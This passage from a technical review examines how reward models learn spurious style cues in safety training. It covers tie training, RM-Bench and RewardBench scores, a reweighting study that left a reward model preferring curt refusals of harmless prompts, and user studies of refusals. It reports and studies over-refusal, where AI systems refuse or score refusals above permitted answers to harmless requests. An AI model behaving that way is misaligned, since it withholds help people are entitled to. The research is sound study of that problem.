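More pairs of the same kinds give a more precise estimate of the same wrong weights. If the second training set has ten times as many pairs of each kind and the penalty stays the same, the weights grow to 5.34 and 2.47. The break-even lead falls from 2.5 to 2.2 units and approaches 2 as the dataset grows further. With only the lopsided safety pairs, $b$ equals $-a$ at any dataset size, and ten times as many pairs raises both weights to 1.96 in magnitude.

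Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance after deployment into two parts. One comes from having a finite sample and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs. The other comes from the difference between training and deployment data and doesn't depend on $n$. They also trained a small neural network on synthetic features and tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed near 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

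Putting weight on a spurious feature does little harm while the feature still correlates with safety. One of the paper's examples is a dataset in which safe responses hedge more than harmful ones. A model trained on it underrates direct safe responses at deployment, and may rate harmful responses as safe if they hedge even more than safe ones.

### Where the two-feature model falls short

A real model reads the prompt, so it can value quality on ordinary requests and curtness on harmful ones. The toy reward can do this with one extra feature, $h$, which is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 otherwise:

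$$r = a\,s + b\,q + d\,h\,q$$

Training on the second dataset, with the same penalty on $d$, gives $a = 1.44$, $b = 1.09$ and $d = -1.44$. Quality has a weight of 1.09 on ordinary prompts but $1.09 - 1.44 = -0.35$ on harmful ones. The ordinary pairs no longer prevent the model from learning that safety means low quality on the prompts that call for refusals.

Comparisons between two safe replies to harmful prompts counteract this. Adding an equal weight of pairs in which the chosen reply is one unit better raises the quality weight on harmful prompts to 1.28. A harmful answer to one of those prompts must then be 1.9 units better than the safe reply to score higher. The original two-feature model would have treated these pairs the same as ordinary ones. A large helpfulness dataset is therefore a poor substitute for comparisons between good and bad refusals.

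Linearity is another simplification. With a negative $b$, each equal drop in quality adds the same bonus, so the highest-scoring refusal would be unreadable. A language model is more likely to learn something bounded, such as "short and sounds like a refusal". Quality also has a ceiling in practice, and a lead of 2.5 units may be impossible or quite common, depending on the scale.

The toy reward also receives $s$ as an input, whereas a language model has to infer harm from the text. The experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that an opening phrase may be much easier to detect than harm.

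*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), a post by the group that developed the theory, acknowledges that training might change how a model represents features instead of just reweighting them. The post still treats reweighting as roughly right for light fine-tuning, because it is plausibly the easiest way to reduce the loss.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with two other training methods on synthetic tasks, including mathematical reasoning and instruction-following. It varied the share of training examples with spurious features from 10% to 90%. Performance often got worse at the higher share, but not always. The toy model is therefore better for identifying what a model could learn from a dataset than for predicting how strongly a given model will learn it.

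### How ties remove a spurious feature

A tie is a training pair whose two responses are equally good but differ in a spurious feature. Moya and colleagues proposed tie training, which mixes ties with the ordinary data and picks the winner of each tie at random. The loss function stays the same.

Random labels may seem to contain nothing to learn, but the two possible labels don't have equal effects. Let $q$ now stand for length alone, and suppose one response is a unit longer. If the longer response gets the "chosen" label, the loss pushes $b$ up with strength $\sigma(-b)$. If the shorter one does, it pushes $b$ down with strength $\sigma(b)$. The average downward push is

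$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(b) - \sigma(-b)\big] = \tfrac12 \tanh\!\big(\tfrac{b}{2}\big)$$

At $b = 1$ the opposing pushes are 0.73 and 0.27, which average to a net push of 0.23 toward zero. A negative $b$ is also pushed toward zero, and at $b = 0$ there is no net push. Labels that contradict the model's existing preference have more effect than labels that agree with it. The two responses are equally safe, so the tie has no direct effect on $a$.

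Adding ties of this kind to the lopsided safety pairs, with equal weight, moves the toy reward's safety weight from $a = 1.06$ to $a = 1.41$ and its length weight from $b = -1.06$ to $b = -0.41$. The safety weight rises because shortness now explains less of the choices. Without the length feature, the safety weight would be 1.63. Moya and colleagues also found, in a linear simulation, that ties moved the weights on real features toward the values they would have without the spurious ones.

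They also derived a bound on how much of the spurious weight remains. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of ordinary pairs in the training data, and let $R$ be the average squared difference in the spurious feature among ties, divided by the same quantity for ordinary pairs. In the simplest case, the remaining fraction is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)R}$$

With $R = 5$, making 10% of the data ties leaves at most 64% of the weight, and making 30% ties leaves at most 32%. This result assumes that score differences are small and that a technical condition holds, under which ties don't indirectly amplify the spurious signal.

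The two responses in a tie have to be equally useful as well as equally safe. If a developer pairs a thoughtful refusal with "I can't help with that" and randomizes the label, the model learns to treat them as equally good. A better tie would be the same refusal in two formats, or with and without a stock apology. The calculation with $h$ also suggests using harmful prompts, since ties on ordinary prompts may not correct a preference specific to refusals.

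The post suggests asking a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then having annotators confirm that the versions are equally good. The developer wouldn't need to know which changed features are spurious. But annotators with a consistent bias will approve ties between responses that aren't equally good, and training on those ties won't remove the bias. In the comments, the authors agreed that training on ties can't make a model's judgment better than the best judgment available for creating them.

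An alternative is to choose pairs in which the better response scores *lower* on the spurious feature. The post calls these aimed preferences. Each one reduces the unwanted weight more than a tie does, but it can also push the weight below zero, so too many can make a model averse to the feature. Lopsided safety pairs act as aimed preferences against fluency. A moderate number keeps fluency from outweighing harm, but too many produce the reward for clumsiness shown in the first row of the table.

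### Results with language models

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, with an invented hotel-recommendation task. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which of two hotels was better. Seven irrelevant details, such as street number and lobby size, correlated almost perfectly with hotel quality in the 5,000 ordinary training pairs. Different test sets kept, removed or reversed that correlation.

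| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant details tracking quality | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant details as different as possible | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The middle row helps rule out that ties work only by adding data, since both models with ties were trained on the same number of pairs. In a separate test that varied the proportion of ties, making 10% of the data ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, about half of the gain from 50% ties.

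The model trained on high-contrast ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which is consistent with some remaining reliance on the irrelevant details. A small weight on details that are exactly reversed relative to quality shrinks the score differences between hotels but doesn't change which one scores higher. If the details are random, the same weight can change the order of hotels that are close in quality.

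*Selective Tie Learning*, by an overlapping group, examines which ties to choose when a developer can use only a few. A tie has no effect if the model already scores its two responses equally. Otherwise, its effect depends on the size of the score difference and on whether correcting that difference also reduces reliance on the spurious feature elsewhere. The second factor takes a lot of computation to calculate, and some ties turn out to be harmful. Under a simplifying assumption about how ties vary, however, the expected benefit of a tie with score difference $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, which grows with the size of $m$. A developer can therefore avoid the calculation by training once on ordinary data, scoring all the ties, and keeping those where the model most strongly prefers one of two equally good responses.

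On a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties and 30.5% for no ties. The advantage was smaller in the blue-diamond experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs (68.4% against 59.3%), where each tie consisted of a safe response with its diamonds and the same response without them. Selected ties also did better on both tasks in a single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B.

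Using all 2,000 diamond ties raised accuracy from 71.1% to 84.0% on test data where the diamonds were unrelated to safety. On test data where the diamonds still predicted the safe response, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6% because the model had stopped using a useful clue. A developer who tests only on data like the training set would see only the drop and might conclude that the ties had made the model worse.

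These pairs are not fully representative of safety data because the researchers kept only those in which annotators had judged the safe response both safer and better. This excluded the conflict pairs that make up much of the natural quality gap. The experiment is good evidence that ties can remove a planted symbol from safety training, but curtness is harder to vary without changing how useful a refusal is.

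The timing of the ties also matters. The main results come from models trained on ordinary pairs and ties together from the start. When the researchers instead added all 2,000 diamond ties after a model had learned from the ordinary pairs, its accuracy on the uninformative-diamond test rose to 81.7%. But its average squared score difference between responses with and without diamonds also rose, from 20.7 to 24.7, whereas training on both from the start reduced it to 0.7, so better accuracy after a late correction doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped relying on the feature.

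Adding ties may also do harm outside these controlled tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to standard DPO reduced performance in translation and summarization. They avoided this drop by changing the formula to give ties their own probability. Their tests measured task performance, not reliance on a spurious feature, so they don't contradict the hotel results, but they give developers a reason to check ordinary performance after adding ties.

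## Testing a reward model with style-controlled pairs

A developer can check a trained reward model for both suspected lessons by varying style separately from substance. The developer writes the good and the bad response to each prompt in several styles, scores every version, and sees whether the good response still scores higher when it is the plainer of the two. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) is a widely used test of this kind.

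### How RM-Bench works

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Of the 441 safety prompts, 284 are should-refuse prompts, in which the user asks for something harmful. For these, the chosen response is a refusal by GPT-4o, and the rejected one is a harmful answer by an "uncensored" open-source Llama model. The other 157 are should-respond prompts, which only sound harmful, like a question about killing an enemy in a video game. For these, the chosen response is GPT-4o's ordinary answer, and the rejected one is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be over-cautious.

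Each response comes in three styles. The original is long and uses Markdown formatting, such as headings, bullets and bold type. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a long plain version, then summarized the plain version to make a short one. In the safety sets, the chosen responses average 25 tokens in the short style, 172 in the long plain style and 385 in Markdown. The rejected responses are slightly longer in each style.

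The test compares every version of the chosen response with every version of the rejected one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The reward model is correct when it scores the chosen response higher, and random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| | Rejected: short | Rejected: long, plain | Rejected: long, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: long, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
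| **Chosen: long, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each the average of three cells. Style favors the right answer in the Easy cells, both answers have the same style in the Normal cells, and style favors the wrong answer in the Hard cells.

### Which cell tests which lesson

The top-right cell is the most informative in both safety sets. On should-refuse prompts, it compares a short refusal with a long, formatted harmful answer, like the wifi pair. A reward model that has learned to prefer fluent responses even when they are harmful fails this comparison. In one example, the user asks how to get past a bank's security system. The short refusal is "I'm not able to engage in that discussion", and the harmful answer is a bulleted list of steps titled "The Art of Bank Heists".

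On should-respond prompts, the top-right cell compares a short helpful answer with a long refusal, so a reward model that favors refusals fails. One prompt asks how to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. The short answer suggests air strikes and tanks. The long refusal suggests focusing on teamwork and treating other players with respect.

But a reward model that favors long responses would also pick that refusal. The other cells help distinguish the two explanations. On Normal, the styles match, so length can't explain a preference for the refusal, and errors are better evidence of a bias toward refusals. On Easy, the helpful answer is longer or more formatted, so a reward model that still prefers the refusal must have a strong bias toward refusals or brevity.

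Published results usually give the Hard average but not the scores for its separate cells. A reward model could get every comparison in the top-right cell wrong and still score 66.7% on Hard. A very high Hard score limits how high the error rate in that cell can be. For example, a score of 97.2% on should-refuse prompts means 24 errors in 852 comparisons. Even if all 24 were in the top-right cell, the error rate there would be only 8.5%.

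### Safety scores from 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, all of them old by now, but the scores show how differently reward models can fail. The four Tülu models in these tables have 13 billion parameters, and each learned from 60,000 pairs from a single dataset. Two are ordinary reward models, and two use the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

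| Should-refuse prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 98.8% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 98.8% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 76.9% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Tülu, HH-RLHF, reward model | 89.2% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| Tülu, HH-RLHF, DPO | 89.9% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| Tülu, Chatbot Arena, reward model | 87.1% | 45.5% | 8.3% |
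| Tülu, Chatbot Arena, DPO | 63.7% | 29.8% | 10.1% |

| Should-respond prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2% | 80.9% | 65.8% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 94.7% | 78.3% | 53.5% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 40.1% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Tülu, HH-RLHF, reward model | 85.1% | 67.3% | 43.9% |
| Tülu, HH-RLHF, DPO | 49.7% | 58.6% | 67.1% |
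| Tülu, Chatbot Arena, reward model | 89.6% | 76.9% | 31.4% |
| Tülu, Chatbot Arena, DPO | 98.7% | 94.3% | 77.1% |

The Skywork, Nemotron and InternLM2 models rarely preferred a harmful answer, even when style favored it. They did worse on should-respond Hard, where InternLM2 picked the more elaborate refusal almost half the time. But InternLM2 was right in 94.7% of the Easy comparisons, so much of its trouble comes from style rather than a general preference for refusals.

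StableLM preferred refusals even when the request was harmless, choosing them in about 60% of comparisons, and style made almost no difference. On should-refuse prompts, the same bias toward refusal gave it the best Hard score in the table, so a test with only harmful prompts would have made it look like one of the safest reward models available.

The two models trained on Chatbot Arena votes are extreme cases of "fluency excuses harm". The ordinary reward model was correct 87.1% of the time when the refusal had the richer style and 8.3% when the harmful answer did. With matched styles its accuracy was close to chance, so it seems to have scored these responses almost entirely on style. The DPO version also scored the harmful answer higher in 70% of the matched comparisons, which suggests it rewarded compliance as well as style.

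The HH-RLHF results are harder to interpret. Many of the safe responses in that dataset are poor, so one might expect models trained on it to prefer curt refusals. The DPO model's results fit this expectation, since it did no better than chance when a long, helpful answer was paired with a shorter refusal and improved when the answer was the shorter one. But it also favored shorter responses in chat and mathematics, while the ordinary reward model trained on the same data tended to favor longer ones. Developers couldn't have predicted both results by auditing the dataset, so they need to test the trained reward model as well.

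### RewardBench's safety subsets

RewardBench, an older test without style control, has 740 safety pairs in five subsets (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*). Four subsets contain prompts the model should refuse: 100 dangerous requests, 100 offensive ones, 154 prompts from XSTest (a set of matched harmful and harmless prompts) and 136 from the Do-Not-Answer dataset. The fifth contains 250 XSTest prompts the model should answer.

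| Reward model | Dangerous | Offensive | XSTest should-refuse | Do-Not-Answer | XSTest should-respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 80.5% | 90.4% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 21.0% | 66.2% | 37.5% | 94.8% |

Each row shows an example of a behavior that Lambert and colleagues identified. ArmoRM usually scores refusals higher for harmful requests and answers higher for harmless ones. Qwen tends to score the refusal higher in both cases, and UltraRM tends to score the answer higher. A reward model that always scored refusals higher would get 490 of the 740 pairs right, so the should-respond score needs to be reported separately.

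Filtering the training data can shift these scores considerably. Two versions of the Zephyr chat model, alpha and beta, differ only in how their developers filtered the UltraFeedback dataset. Alpha scores 74.3 on safety and beta scores 61.0, a difference Lambert and colleagues attribute to the removal of refusals.

RewardBench is a good quick check for these broad tendencies. It can't show whether UltraRM prefers harmful answers for their content or for their length and polish, because it has only one version of each response. RM-Bench may also be better at predicting how a reward model will affect training. Liu and colleagues took four reward models from the Tülu series and looked at how well the language models already trained with them did on mathematics, code and safety tasks. That performance had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench scores and 0.21 with RewardBench scores, although with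 so few reward models neither correlation was statistically significant.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The best reward models are now much less sensitive to style. In 2024 the leader on RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6% on Hard across all four domains. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reproduces scores for the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, released in 2025. The Llama-3.1-8B model in that series scores 86.5% on Hard, and a version trained on a larger set of 40 million preference pairs scores 93.5%.

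These figures average the scores from four domains, so they could hide a weakness in safety. But an overall Hard score of 93.5% requires at least 74% on safety, even with perfect scores in the other three domains.

Size and training data still matter a lot. The smallest model in the same series, with 0.6 billion parameters, gets 54.8% on Hard. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available reward models and found Hard scores between 44.6% and 60.0%. Its method edits only a reward model's last layer, which turns internal features into a score, and raised the average from 52.5% to 60.8%.

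The *BiasReducer* experiments also show that a reward model can pass its style bias on to the model it trains. Training the small chat model Qwen3-4B with one of the unedited reward models lengthened its average response from 274 words to 331. With the edited version, responses averaged 285 words, and an AI judge rated them slightly higher.

### An attempt to remove length bias

*Patterning in Practice* also reports that reducing length bias made a reward model much worse on should-respond prompts. Wang and colleagues trained the model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public preference dataset. Before any correction, it scored 96.9% on should-refuse Hard and 74.9% on should-respond Hard. When the paired responses had matching styles, its should-respond accuracy was 92.2%, so most of its should-respond errors on Hard seem to come from a preference for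 long or formatted responses.

To correct this, the researchers gave every training pair a new weight and trained again. First they estimated how each pair affects the model's loss on RM-Bench. They took many slightly perturbed copies of the trained model and recorded each copy's loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. For a training pair with loss $\ell_j$ and a benchmark loss $\phi$, the estimated effect, or susceptibility, is

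$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\big]$$

where $L$ is the average training loss and the covariance is taken over the copies. If copies that fit pair $j$ unusually well also do well on Hard, then giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard.

The researchers then specified the changes they wanted, which were a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. A higher loss on Easy sounds undesirable, but a model that relies on length gets some of those comparisons right for the wrong reason. The new weight of each pair is

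$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu\big)_j, \qquad d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$$

Here $d\mu$ lists the desired changes for Easy, Normal and Hard, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\chi^{\dagger}$ (the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities) gives the smallest reweighting that should produce those changes. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 5.3% of pairs whose weights were negative.

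Judged by its total scores, the correction was a success. Averaged over five training runs, it raised Hard accuracy across the whole benchmark by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, while overall accuracy hardly changed. On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark with different prompts, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

On should-respond prompts, though, Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points, from 96.3% to 52.2%. The reward model now scored a shorter or plainer refusal higher than a good, detailed answer to a harmless question almost half the time.

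### Why the correction produced a taste for short refusals

Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs that resembled the failed comparisons. They searched the responses for refusal phrases, such as "I must decline", and calculated the average weight of four groups of pairs.

| Pairs in the Skywork data | Number | Average new weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither response is a refusal | 68,510 | 0.989 |
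| Only the chosen response is a refusal | 2,384 | 0.962 |
| Only the rejected response is a refusal | 3,466 | 0.514 |
| Both are refusals | 148 | 0.877 |

For pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal, the correction cut the average weight to about half. The effect was strongest in the 2,112 of these pairs whose chosen response had more than twice as many words as the refusal. Their average weight was 0.270, and 27.3% had a negative weight. On the negatively weighted pairs, the second round of training taught the model that the refusal was better.

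Nearly all of these pairs (1,956) came from WildGuard's data, and all but one of those had a harmless prompt written to look suspicious. For example, one user wants a scene for erotic fan fiction in which two lovers quietly put out a campfire, and the rejected response refuses to describe how to smother a campfire.

A pair that ranks a longer answer to a harmless request above a refusal teaches the reward model both that harmless requests should be answered and that longer responses are better. The researchers wanted only to reduce the model's reliance on style. Giving these pairs less weight helped with that, but it also removed much of the evidence against needless refusals. Pairs in which refusal was the right response kept almost their full weight, so the training data shifted toward refusing.

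Length seems to explain about 60% of the reduction for the 2,112 pairs. The researchers also checked 10,153 pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long as a rejected response that wasn't a refusal, and the average weight of these pairs was 0.560. The rest of the reduction may come from the Easy set, which includes comparisons between a long answer and a short refusal. Giving less weight to training pairs of that form therefore also helps the correction raise the loss on Easy.

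To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and trained again. The drop in should-respond Easy accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain in overall Hard accuracy rose slightly to 14.6 points.

| Training data | Should-respond Easy | Should-respond Normal | Should-respond Hard | Hard, all domains | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
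| New weights | 52.2% | 75.4% | 89.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| New weights, 2,112 pairs restored | 83.0% | 87.7% | 92.8% | 57.0% | 76.0% |
| Separate targets for each domain | 94.6% | 93.2% | 84.7% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

Just 2.8% of the training pairs caused most of the damage, and length bias could be reduced without weakening them. Some preference for brevity remained after the repair, since should-respond accuracy was still lower on Easy than on Hard. The repair didn't change the weights of the other pairs with rejected refusals, including 587 in which the chosen response was up to twice as long as the refusal.

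A single correction did not suit all domains. On chat prompts it worked almost perfectly, with 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, so the more elaborate response no longer had an advantage. On code prompts it changed almost nothing. On should-respond prompts it replaced a preference for length with a stronger preference for brevity. Too many aimed preferences can similarly push a weight below zero.

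The last row of the table is from a second experiment, in which the researchers set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and the two safety sets. This protected the should-respond scores without manual repair. But the gain on Hard was smaller (10.2 points), RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points, and 18.1% of pairs had their labels swapped.

The researchers also tried reweighting by length difference alone, which needs no susceptibilities. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3% and RewardBench 2 accuracy dropped by 9.4 points. They matched the scale of the length-based weights to that of their own weights instead of tuning it, so weaker reweighting might do better.

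One limitation of the study is that RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main measure of success. The researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The method takes a lot of computation, with about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors needed to estimate the susceptibilities. Other models can reuse the weights to some extent. The new weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

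Developers can easily apply the finding about rejected refusals without using the method. Before they filter or reweight data to reduce length bias, it's worth counting the pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal and keeping the weight of those pairs unchanged. Afterward, it's best to check the should-respond Easy score first, because the overall average may barely change. Other debiasing methods can similarly shift a bias elsewhere.

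### What style-controlled tests miss

The harmful requests in RM-Bench are mostly blatant, such as how to make a bomb. The 2024 Skywork model scored 97.2% on should-refuse Hard but only 33.9% on chat Hard, 30.7% on code and 28.4% on mathematics. In those three domains, the rejected response contains an error that is often subtle. The model clearly had a strong preference for style, but obvious harm outweighed it. In the toy reward $r = as + bq$, the safety term is large for a bomb recipe. For an answer whose neutrally worded facts could help someone do harm, the term may be no larger than the penalty for a wrong fact. Good style could then outweigh it, even in a model that scores high on blatant harms.

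The safety sets are also small. With 157 should-respond prompts, a Hard score of 75% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 4 to 7 points, depending on how closely the three comparisons for each prompt agree. Retraining adds more variation, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points in the should-respond Hard score across the five runs with the original weights. A difference of two or three points between reward models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

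The three versions of a refusal differ in content as well as style. In the bank example, the long refusal explains that bypassing the security system is illegal and suggests taking any concerns to the bank. The short version gives neither the explanation nor the suggestion. This makes should-refuse Hard a realistic test of the quality gap, but its results can't separate the effects of length, formatting and the missing explanation on a reward model.

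A reward model could also do well on both safety sets by recognizing truly harmful prompts and looking for a refusal phrase. None of the comparisons is designed to detect this, because the harmful answers don't open with an apology. A developer could add stock apologies to the harmful answers and score them again, as Feng and colleagues did when they tested guard models.

RM-Bench never compares two refusals with each other, although this would be the clearest test of whether a reward model has learned to associate safety with low quality. The comparison needs no new text, because the reward model already scores six responses per prompt and the grid uses only nine of the 15 possible pairs. On should-refuse prompts, the developer could check how often the bare refusal outscores one that includes an explanation. If it usually does, the reward model has probably learned to score curt refusals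 higher, even if it never scores a harmful answer above a refusal.

Styles other than length and Markdown can also influence a reward model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork data. They rewrote responses to add one feature at a time and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. For list-style formatting, the figure was 65.5%.

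These results matter for safety because a harmful answer can sound expert and a refusal can be vague. A reward model that ignores length and Markdown could still score a harmful answer too highly because it sounds technical.

Newer reward models may have the opposite problem with length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school mathematics problems to compare a wrong answer with concise and wordy versions of a correct one. An older reward model preferred the wordy version, but several recent ones penalized it so much that they chose the wrong answer more often. All five models tested also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. A careful reply to a sensitive question often needs both some explanation and some hedging, so a reward model with these biases could penalize it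 despite scoring well on RM-Bench.

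## Using human votes and AI judges as safety labels

Two reward models trained on Chatbot Arena votes had the lowest should-refuse scores in the RM-Bench tables. They usually scored a long harmful answer above a short refusal. A reward model of the same size trained on HH-RLHF did far better, so the votes are the likely cause. If writing quality sways the people who supply the labels, a reward model that fits those labels accurately can learn to prefer fluent responses even when they are harmful. AI judges, which now supply many preference labels, have a different bias.

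### How Arena voters treat refusals

Visitors to Chatbot Arena choose their own prompts and can declare a tie instead of picking a winner. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of their comparisons, each with a single prompt. He labeled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier that was right on 88% of the test responses to sort the rest.

In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request is illegal, immoral or unsafe. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks the information or ability, for example when someone asks for the current gold price. In a disclaimer, it raises one of these concerns but still attempts the task.

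| Response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against normal answers. A record of 8% wins and 51% losses puts them about 1.9 points below their average opponent under the Bradley-Terry model, ignoring ties, since $\ln(8/51) \approx -1.85$. A reward model trained on these votes would learn a penalty of roughly that size.

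Many of these losses were probably deserved. Pasch ran the prompts that led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them. The rest included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A developer would want voters to penalize over-refusal, such as refusing to tell a joke.

The penalty was smaller for harmful requests but didn't disappear. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%. For the 443 prompts that the tool tagged as illicit, refusals won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%. Even on those prompts, a reward model would learn to score the refusal about 0.8 points lower. But Pasch didn't check whether the winning responses were harmful, so some refusals may have lost to better refusals.

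Voters did prefer some refusals to others. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate about 9 points higher. Refusals closer in meaning to the user's prompt also did slightly better. Both results fit the idea that people prefer refusals that address their request over stock phrases.

It is less clear why ethical refusals did worse than technical ones. Li and colleagues point out that an ethical reason shifts the blame for the refusal onto the user, which people may resent. But Pasch's ethical category also includes refusals that give no reason, such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" in reply to a question about hacking. Ethical and technical refusals also follow different prompts, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

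### What people prefer to a bare refusal

An experiment can hold the prompts fixed and vary only the response. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight responses. The queries were neutral, such as a request for classic jokes, and the researchers gave participants a benign or malicious motive for asking. For the jokes, the benign motive was to compile a coffee-table book, and the malicious one was to reuse them in ways that might offend particular groups.

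GPT-4o wrote five responses to each query. The table gives average ratings on 7-point scales, calculated from the coefficients of the study's regression.

| Response | What it does | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers completely | 5.38 | 5.96 | 5.52 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable detail or an open refusal | 3.96 | 5.34 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
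| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | 2.59 | 4.25 | 2.78 | 4.57 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 2.30 | 4.51 | 2.84 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | Declines in one line | 1.70 | 3.60 | 2.07 | 5.15 |

Participants rated full compliance highest on every measure. Partial compliance came second and lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points, compared with 3.45 for a direct refusal. Adding a reason to a refusal raised its appropriateness rating by almost a point but raised its helpfulness rating less.

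Full compliance also ranked first when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign motives did. They base this on the interaction terms in a second regression, but those terms are misleading on their own because the regression also includes a variable for whether the response suited the motive, and the motive and response type together fully determine that variable.

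Adding up all the coefficients for each combination gives the opposite result for direct refusals. Participants rated them 1.1 points more appropriate and 0.7 points more satisfying when the motive was malicious. They took the motive into account, but even when it was malicious, they rated full compliance 1.7 points more appropriate than a direct refusal.

This may be because the full answers were harmless in themselves. The researchers screened every response for harmful content, and a list of classic jokes, for example, contains the same jokes whatever the user plans to do with them. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how much people dislike refusals, but it only weakly supports the claim that they would prefer dangerous instructions to a refusal.

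Partial compliance also has drawbacks that the ratings don't measure. The partially compliant reply to the request for jokes was that humor has long been part of human culture. That reply is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that anything was withheld, so it is less honest than an explained refusal. Zheng and colleagues warn that partial compliance could leave harmful information in the response or seem to approve of a harmful aim. These are reasons not to make it a training target based on user ratings alone.

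### Whether users leave after a refusal

A company could also use behavior instead of votes and ratings as its signal, by checking whether people keep chatting after a refusal. Simply comparing refused and answered conversations would be misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) avoids this problem by using the randomness of chat models. The same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same prompt, so conversation logs contain something close to a natural experiment.

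Kireyev used two public collections of logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept prompts with at least a slight moderation risk. Let $T = 1$ if the model's first reply was a refusal, and let $Y = 1$ if the user then sent another message. The method estimates

$$\tau = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,]$$

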